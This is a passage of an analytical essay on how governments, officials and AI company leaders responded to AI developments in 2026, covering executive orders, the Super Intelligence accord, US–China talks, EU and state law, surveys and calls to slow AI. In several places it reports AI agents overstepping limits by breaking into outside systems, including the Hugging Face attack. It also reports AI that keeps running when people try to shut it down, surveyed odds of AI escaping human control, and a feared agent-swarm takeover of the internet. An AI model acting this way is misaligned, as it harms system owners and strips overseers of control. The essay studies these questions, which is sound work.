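In 2026, Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under it, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model is one, and may then give the government up to 30 days' access before sharing the model with other trusted partners. Trump expressly ruled out using this process to require a licence or any other compulsory approval.

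Much of the order is about defending computer systems. Trump told agencies to protect their own networks, set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. Narayanan and Kapoor say these are the organisations that will be at real risk, so this part of the order is close to the resilience they recommend. But it didn't provide the transparency, audits or protection for safety researchers that they had found missing in May.

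In *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter called the order the administration's "most significant step toward federal oversight" of AI. That may be true, mainly because the earlier steps were so small. Frazier and Rozenshtein had written of the May draft that voluntary measures were the furthest this administration's policy would go. They supported the draft but saw real drawbacks in it. Officials who help choose the trusted partners can favour some companies over others, and CAISI may not have enough staff to keep up, since developers once released six models in three months.

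The government did restrict AI in the spring, but without a published rule. Jones Walker, another law firm, says that on 30 April the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets selected organisations use Mythos to find flaws in their software. By Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria, this was a more extraordinary measure than anything in the June order. It was precautionary, it burdened organisations that had done nothing wrong, and it apparently bypassed the normal rulemaking process. It also kept a defensive tool from organisations that wanted to protect themselves.

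### "Super intelligence" and the accord

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Trump said that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes the speech and argues that such terms mislead lawmakers by presenting software as a mind that might rebel or save everyone. On that view, officials would do better to regulate AI as a set of computational tools. Narayanan and Kapoor would largely agree, while Kokotajlo's team would reply that a tool can become an agent regardless of what lawmakers call it.

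On 29 September Trump made the word official with an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence", except where the law prevents it. According to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers exactly the technologies that the law already calls AI. It therefore applies to a federal spam filter that learns from examples. Trump also asked his science adviser to propose a new legal definition within 60 days, by 28 November.

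The order is poor evidence that the White House expects what Kokotajlo's team expects. Trump does think AI is a very large change. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, he told reporters that people called it bigger than the Industrial Revolution and "far bigger than the internet". But he was talking about AI's importance, not about machines that outthink people at everything.

On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Two law firm summaries, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), describe its four layers of oversight. Each company will monitor its models during training and use to keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. An internal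 team will check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor will check it again, and an independent board committee will read the audits and make sure the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it has no other means of enforcement, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

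On 3 December, officials met the companies to discuss how to carry out the accord. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates they agreed. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. The accord moves toward the independent audits that both camps want. But the company pays the auditor, and the commitments reported so far don't oblige it to publish the findings, so outsiders might never learn if it ignored a bad audit.

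The administration is also looking at how far existing law applies to AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump set up in October. Despite its name, the group is treating AI much as a government would treat a faulty product, by considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies responsible for wrongdoing. It should report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

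### Talks between Washington and Beijing

When Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the dialogue would meet by November. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

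Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that the US and China expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. But Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel when the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

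In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which drew on China's official news agency. Bessent then said that the presidents had agreed people must always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In 2024 Biden and Xi had agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. The new understanding is broader but vaguer, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither side put it in a written statement. The understanding would also allow a commander to approve whatever a machine recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that this is likely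 under the pressure of war unless governments define which decisions people must make.

During the same trip, Trump told a summit of Pacific countries that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed care. His opposition to regulation is compatible with a hotline, which doesn't limit what either country may build. Neither position is close to the verified slowdown that Kokotajlo's team wants, which would need inspectors and binding limits.

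Presidents Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Frequent meetings make it easier to negotiate limits later, if both governments come to want them. The two governments are still in dispute over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected.

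### Binding laws in Europe and the American states

The European Union has gone further than other governments in legislating on AI, while talking much less about superintelligence. Under its AI Act of 2024, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, testing models, ordering companies to withdraw them, and fining companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

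At the same time, the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into products such as machinery, the date moves from August 2027 to August 2028. Officials argued that the technical standards weren't ready. The EU has in effect treated the models as more urgent than their everyday uses. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are serious, a delay of up to 16 months will do limited harm. But if AI's capabilities double every four months, the systems that employers can buy in December 2027 will be about 16 times as capable, by that measure, as those of August 2026.

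American states have regulated AI in areas where Congress has not. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to a count cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. These are ordinary measures that overlap with the joint recommendations of Narayanan, Kapoor and Kokotajlo's team.

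The White House and the industry have tried to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill would have banned state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override laws such as Colorado's. By then Colorado had replaced its law with a weaker one, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 despite the industry's request for a veto.

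The dispute depends partly on how fast officials think AI is changing. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, describes a debate on 1 December about a proposal to block some state laws for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Someone who expects change to take decades might think three years is a short wait for a better national law.

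### Congress after the elections

Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in the elections of 3 November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress takes over in January. Many of its members want much stronger measures on AI than the White House does, and some use "superintelligence" in something like its original sense. In November, Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

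Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the main bills. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require safety plans, independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Lori Trahan, who wrote the bill with Jay Obernolte, a Republican, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. She also wants companies to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

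The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further, forbidding the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced AI until a new federal agency exists. Its definition includes the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. METR's findings at Anthropic and the agent incidents of 2026 suggest that existing models do at least some of this. The bill could therefore cover systems far weaker than its title suggests, depending on how many of the criteria a model has to meet.

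Trump can veto any of these bills. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds majority in both chambers, so at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join every Democrat. An override is conceivable for audits and incident reports, which have Republican supporters, but very unlikely for a ban. House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members and plans to help write bills and advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions. The most likely change before January is a set of chip export limits, which House leaders of both parties support adding to the annual defence bill.

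### Why strong words go with mild measures

The table classifies the main texts by the four questions. "Not stated" means that the text gives no clear answer.

| Text | What AI can do | How fast society changes | How dangerous it is | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | A great deal, much of it poorly understood | Fast but uncertain | Possibly catastrophic | Research and cooperation |
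| Biden's order, 2023 | Solve urgent problems or cause serious harm | Fast | Many harms, from fraud to weapons | Reports to the government |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | Intolerable above some level | Limits that companies set themselves |
| Vance's Paris speech, 2025 | As much as the steam engine | Soon, without replacing workers | Less than the danger of overregulation | Few rules |
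| US Action Plan, 2025 | Start an industrial revolution | Held back by slow adoption | A risk to national security | Fewer rules, wider use, some testing |
| China's AI Plus, 2025 | Improve almost every sector | Largely complete by 2035 | Manageable | Adoption targets |
| US order, June 2026 | Find and exploit software flaws | Not stated | Serious for cybersecurity | Voluntary early access, better defences |
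| US accord and renaming order, September 2026 | "Super intelligence" | Fast | Models may enter systems without permission | Self-policing |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, 2026 | Many kinds of task | Not stated | Serious enough to threaten society | Legal duties and fines |

The governments that used the most dramatic language about AI didn't choose the strongest measures. Trump uses "super intelligence" to praise AI's power and value, and someone who thinks a technology is enormously powerful and almost completely good has a reason to promote it. His language seems to contradict his policy only if readers give the word its meaning in *AI 2027*, where superintelligence may kill everyone.

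*Incidents* explain the timing of government action better than its content. The fear of Mythos came shortly before the May draft, and the accord followed a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside systems. The summer's incidents were more serious than anything that had happened by May, yet the White House responded with a lighter measure. Crowell & Moring wrote that it "apparently went in the other direction" from the June order.

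The evidence for *lobbying* is unusually direct because reporters established who called the president and when. In *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order*, Kahn (2026) gives Zuckerberg and Sacks a key role. Yet the calls delayed the order by only 12 days, and the text hardly changed. The cut from 90 days to 30 may have been a concession to the industry, but nobody has shown that the calls caused it. The industry also lost a Senate vote 99 to 1 and failed to stop Connecticut's law. Lobbying seems to work best when one person can decide alone, though even then its effect on the order was modest.

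Trump has given rivalry with China as his reason more than once, but he hasn't applied it consistently. In December 2025, his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. On 21 May, Trump said that letting the government look at new American models might make the country lose its lead. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. Supporters of the sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology. That view is coherent, but it means rivalry can justify selling chips as easily as withholding them, so rivalry alone doesn't explain much.

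Public opinion affected the government's words more than its rules, at least until November. Hindustan Times reports that the renaming was meant to improve AI's image, and cites a poll in which 71% of people wanted stricter limits. In May, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked for compulsory testing, without success. Then 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. Much of the voters' anger is about electricity bills and jobs, which are problems of a normal technology. Some of the legislators who benefited from that anger now propose to ban superintelligence, which is a different concern.

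Nearly all the texts since 2025 express *economic hopes*. An American trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from companies adopting AI faster. The estimate depends on the group's assumption that state rules slow adoption, but rules can also speed it up. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that large companies may hesitate to use new models if nobody has checked them, and Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about the law that made electronic signatures valid. So a government that cared only about growth could still want safety tests.

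Incidents led to the American measures, but economic hopes and dislike of regulation best explain why they were voluntary. A president's powers also limit what he can do, whatever he believes about AI. He can rename the technology on his own, but he needs Congress to create a lasting licensing system.

### What officials have read

Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, which Axios also reported. In the same interview, he doubted that the United States could pause AI development, because China might continue. He also expected AI to create jobs as well as destroy them, and noted that cash machines hadn't eliminated bank tellers. He thus took the race with China seriously while holding a fairly normal view of AI's economic effects. Derek Thompson defends the same combination of views but concludes that the government should restrict AI.

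*AI 2027* may have made Vance more worried, but there is little sign that it changed policy. More than a year after it came out, Axios wrote that the administration had only just come around to the idea of AI safety. Mythos is a more likely cause of that shift, since officials acted within weeks of learning what it could do. *AI 2027* may even have strengthened the case against a pause. In its story, China is close behind, and the committee that votes to continue does so partly because it fears losing.

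Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments have also reached officials with less publicity. Before their essay, they and others argued that governments should judge an open-weight model by the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency used this test when it advised the government to monitor open-weight models and not restrict them yet. Narayanan also presented the case for slow diffusion at a World Bank conference. Like the essay, the American Action Plan and China's AI Plus emphasize adoption. That doesn't show that their drafters had read it, because economists had made the same argument about computers a generation earlier.

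## What policymakers say when surveyed

Official texts show what governments were willing to sign, which may differ from what their drafters believe. Surveys are a direct way to find out what those people think. The most detailed one so far covers American national security officials, and its median date for AGI is 18 years earlier than that of a well-known expert panel. The gap is hard to interpret because the two surveys used different questions and sampled different people.

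### The national security survey

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, asked 111 people more than 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87% were current or former US government employees, typically with ten years' service. Of these, 47% had worked in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department and 17% in Congress. The other 13% of respondents were mainly academics and technical experts.

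The survey, reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, defined "AGI-like systems" as future AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Respondents estimated when the chance of such systems would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The median year for a 50% chance was 2032, and 80% of respondents chose 2035 or earlier. The median year for a 90% chance was 2040. For superintelligence the median was 2038, although 20 people said it would never follow. The 2032 date is close to the revised forecasts of Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, which run from 2030 to 2035.

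The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, though the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%. Respondents were less worried about mass death. Forty percent saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than ten million people before 2050, and 26% saw at least a 10% chance. Most put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many evidently think AI could escape control without killing millions.

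The institute misreported the 33% figure on its web page, which says that 33% of respondents expected loss of control. In the full report, 33% is the median probability respondents gave, and someone who gives an event a one-in-three chance doesn't expect it to happen. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying at the launch that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years, which her own data contradict.

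Another of the institute's headline figures is that 61% of those who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. But only 56 people gave a usable answer to both, so the 61% represents about 34 people, less than a third of the sample. Nine of them chose the same range for both answers. Of those who answered the question about acceptable risk, 24% said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

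The respondents agree with Kokotajlo's team about dates, but many have views similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's on how the armed forces will adopt AI. They expect shortages of skilled staff, fear of failure, slow procurement and incompatible data systems to hold adoption back. One wrote that the military with "the highest learning rate" would outperform others even if its AI were slightly worse, which is close to Jeffrey Ding's argument about diffusion.

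Their views on danger and policy don't fully match either camp's. They ranked deliberate misuse by adversaries as the top threat, and 72% placed it in their top three. Of the 42 who answered the optional cybersecurity section, 57% expected AI to favour attackers, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan are optimistic about defenders. Yet 81% of those 42 thought AI was very likely to improve every listed kind of cyber defence. Nearly all respondents (96%) wanted people to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 61% favoured arms control agreements on AI weapons, while 10% opposed them. On the general choice between speed and safety, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed.

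### Who answered

IST's staff invited people they knew professionally and asked them to suggest others, so the sample was not random. They sent 350 invitations, offering $150 for a completed survey, and just under a third of those invited took part. Of the respondents, 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably contains too many people who consider AI an important issue.

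The respondents' comments suggest that their views are unusual in the national security community. They agreed almost unanimously that the community underestimates the pace of AI progress, and one complained that "we are fighting the war of 2023 still". If they are right about their colleagues, a random sample of officials would give later dates for AGI, so the survey is best read as the view of officials who work on AI. Their views still matter because they write the threat assessments and draft the policies.

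The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey and was IST's partner in the project, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A sponsor's interests can affect which questions a survey includes, and this one included many about catastrophe. But the sponsorship is not evidence that anyone altered the answers, and two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which is not campaigning for a ban.

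Seventeen respondents, about one in seven, gave forecasts in an impossible order, such as a later year for a 10% chance than for a 50% chance. The researchers kept these respondents' middle estimates and discarded the other two. Their trouble with the format is a reason not to read much into the exact years.

The timing probably affected the answers too. The survey opened shortly after Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do, and it closed six days before OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed further incidents over the following two weeks, so the same people might have been more worried in September. Only 26% of those who answered the question thought it would be difficult or impossible to regain control of an AI agent that exceeded its limits in a cyber operation, while 48% said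 that depended entirely on how people had set up the agent.

### Why an expert panel says 2050

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their dates are close to those of professional forecasters, citing a model from the AI Futures Project and a Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI, a lower standard than human-level ability in all domains. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a much later date from a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers surveyed at about the same time, from 20 April to 11 May.

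| | National security survey | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as AGI | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | A commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks |
| Limit on cost | None | At most five times the cost of human labour |
| What has to happen | Such systems emerge | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists |
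| Condition | None | This happens before 2100 |
| Median year | 2032 | 2050 |

The condition makes the panel's date earlier, so it can't explain why that date is later than the other survey's. The median expert saw an 80% chance that the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100, and the 2050 date is conditional on that happening. Without the condition, the chance of AGI falls from 50% to 40% (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050 and from 75% to 60% by 2065, so it reaches 50% in about 2057. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate answers, but it widens the gap between the surveys from 18 years to about 25.

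The gap in confidence is even larger. The median security official was 90% sure of AGI by 2040, while the panel's median estimate was 25% by 2039, or about 20% without the condition.

The definition could explain much more. A system might have human-level knowledge in 2032 and still be too unreliable to replace a good tax lawyer, or cost ten times as much as she does. It would then count as AGI for many of the security officials but not for the panel. The word "every" makes the panel's definition especially strict, since a single occupation where AI falls short is enough to delay the date. The panel also had to predict when most of its members would agree that AGI existed, and they might take years to agree. The security survey's definition may be stricter in one respect, because "all domains" could include physical work, which the panel's definition leaves out.

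The panel's other answers also suggest that the definition matters. Its median expert thought AI would probably complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, so doubts about rapid progress in software don't explain the late date for AGI. In an older survey, wording alone moved the date by 69 years. AI researchers in 2023 gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, a result that Sarma and colleagues cite, but the date for machines being able to do every *occupation* was 2116. A gap of 18 or 25 years is unremarkable by comparison.

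The entire gap could therefore come from differences in definition and wording, or from differences in who was surveyed. Nobody has asked the same group both questions, so it's unknown how much each cause contributes.

The panel's date may also be too late. Its median expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to have a time horizon of 3.4 hours at 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In an earlier round, AI's benchmark results outpaced most of the panel's near-term forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Forecasters can underestimate AI's progress on coding tests and still be right about every occupation, but their record is a reason not to assume that 2050 is a more sober forecast than 2032.

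### Legislators, their staff and other officials

Most other surveys of policymakers don't ask about AGI. The best-known British one is the Appraise Network's *MP survey 2023*, for which YouGov questioned a representative sample of 108 members of Parliament (MPs) in May 2023. It found that 44% felt optimistic about AI but only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. Verdict reported that 45% thought AI was developing too fast. Of these MPs, 60% put safety first in introducing AI and 14% put growth and innovation first, according to Information Age's *Just 6% of MPs confident in UK regulators to monitor AI*. Two years later, the British government was emphasising growth. The MPs may have changed their minds, or ministers may never have shared their priorities. The 2024 election also replaced about half the House of Commons.

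The more recent American surveys cover narrower questions. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reported in February that 57% of the congressional aides polled wanted a mixture of federal and state rules for AI. Only 37% wanted federal rules alone, as the White House does, according to HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*. Support for a mixture was highest among Republican women, at 77%. These answers concern who should regulate AI, and an aide could give any of them regardless of when, or whether, she expected superintelligence.

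*What Washington Says About AGI*, a January 2026 blog post, offers a substitute for a survey of Congress. It used one AI model to look up every member's public statements and another to score how seriously each member took AGI. Awareness of AGI was not widespread and did not obviously differ by party. The search found no substantial statement about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. The post calls the exercise subjective and noisy. The scores also reflect only public statements, which may differ from what members would tell a pollster in confidence.

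The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed its members and partner institutions from 30 April to 16 June 2026. Brandt and Segal report 362 responses in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, but only about 28 people, or 12% of those who named their sector, worked in national government. Asked how many actors would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, 54% of respondents expected the ability to spread to dozens of states and other groups, while 46% expected it to stay with two or three. The answer affects whether restrictions could last. Only 5% thought their country's institutions were keeping pace with AI.

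### Whether officials have changed their minds

Measuring a change of opinion requires asking comparable people the same question at least twice. Two surveys of officials come close to doing this. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares answers from 2022 and 2023, which are too old to show how officials reacted to the models and incidents of 2026. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that 27% of the 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff surveyed said AI informed their views on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. This is good evidence that more officials use AI, but an official can use a chatbot to summarise a bill without having any opinion about AGI.

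No one appears to have published repeat surveys of comparable national officials on when they expect AGI or how dangerous they think AI is, so surveys can't yet show whether their beliefs have shifted. Comparing the 2023 survey of MPs with the 2026 survey of security officials wouldn't show this either, because the countries, jobs and questions all differ.

Even a proper repeat of the poll, with the same number of respondents, would have to differ by around 12 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, because 108 respondents out of 650 MPs gives a margin of error of about nine points either way. Asking the same people again can detect smaller changes. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters to predict, on a ten-point scale, how important AI would be in 2040. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. A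 level of 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and the share of experts who thought this level most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Reaching that level by 2040 would be fast by Narayanan and Kapoor's standards.

### Whether policymakers expect AGI sooner than researchers

In March 2025, Salvaggio argued in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* that policymakers were acting as if AGI were near, although most researchers disagreed. As evidence of researchers' views, he cited a survey of 475 of them by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. But that question was about methods, so a researcher could doubt that scaling would be enough and still expect someone to find a better method by 2030.

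He had less evidence about policymakers. He cited no survey of them and relied mainly on an interview with Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI. Salvaggio rightly points out that Buchanan and his interviewer kept changing what they meant by AGI, from a system that does almost anything a person can do at a computer to one that sometimes exceeds human abilities. That is a reason to question what officials mean when they say AGI is close, but it doesn't show when they expect it.

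The 2026 surveys give only weak support to Salvaggio's claim. The security officials' date was 2032 and the experts' was 2050, but the officials had a looser definition to work with, and most of them were AI specialists who complained that their colleagues were too slow to take AI seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) compared groups within its own panel, where everyone answers the same questions, and found no systematic differences between policy professionals and computer scientists. Policy professionals on an expert panel aren't typical officials either, but this comparison keeps the definitions constant, and it counts against Salvaggio's claim.

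The officials and the researchers may be closer than he feared on what kind of AI to build. In the survey he cites, 77% of researchers preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. Only 10% of the security officials surveyed in 2026 wanted developers to prioritize AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous.

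## How corporate leaders see AI

The security officials in the 2026 survey expected AGI soon but thought the armed forces would be slow to adopt AI. In business, different groups hold those two views. Leaders of companies that build AI talk about superintelligence and how to limit it, while leaders of companies that buy AI mostly report that it has changed little so far. On average, the buyers expect it to raise productivity by a percent or two over three years.

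Builders and buyers of AI each have evidence that the other lacks. Builders use new models months before the public does, while buyers see how well models work with their own invoices, staff and customers. Both also have reasons to exaggerate. Their spending is a useful check on their claims, although a company can have several reasons to spend on AI.

### The builders who want to slow down

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has warned about AI for years but asked the industry to slow down only in September 2026. In January he wrote a 38-page essay about the "real danger" that AI smarter than people would damage civilisation, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Another of his essays, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, complained that governments were too slow and compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.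 By September he had also concluded that AI was developing too quickly.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for pacing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which supports this claim, at least for his own company. The second was that OpenAI had lost control of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same flaws could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers. This warning would be hard to refute even if no takeover happened in that time, because that wouldn't show that no swarm had been capable of one.

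He proposed that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them with the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. By "pacing" he meant taking enough time to make each model safe, which he said did not require companies to stop training. He had seen little sense in the calls for a pause in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He now thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

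Altman answered, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Amodei disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how fast AI will change things as well as how dangerous it is. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, which would require treatments to get through trials and approvals much faster than they expect.

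Amodei and Altman both went further on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and safety thresholds for further progress. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the government could block models that testers found unsafe, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

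Anthropic took some steps without waiting for a law. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that it postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose. If capability doubles every four months, six weeks is about a third of the doubling time. Anthropic has so far given up little compared with the danger Amodei describes, though a company that fears its rivals has good reason to accept weaker limits on itself than it would set for the whole industry.

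Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may be. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that people might lose control of an AI far beyond their understanding even if it were perfectly aligned. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. They suggest basing the limits mainly on perplexity, the measure that Pachocki published. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman admitted that limiting superintelligence was not a natural position for him to be excited about.

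The two proposals differ mainly over who would decide. Amodei wants public agencies or licensed testers to have the power to stop a company, while Altman and Brockman rely on standards that the laboratories agree among themselves. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. In their essay, they complain that OpenAI has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. An agreement that nobody verifies would leave OpenAI in the same position.

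Kokotajlo's colleagues thought Amodei's second essay was a step in the right direction but not nearly enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably need an international deal. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, but he also wants AI's benefits and believes that it can be built safely. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be built safely. thezvi also objects that Amodei never says whether he would accept a pause that every country joined, which would show how much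 of his opposition depends on China.

### The builders who see less need to

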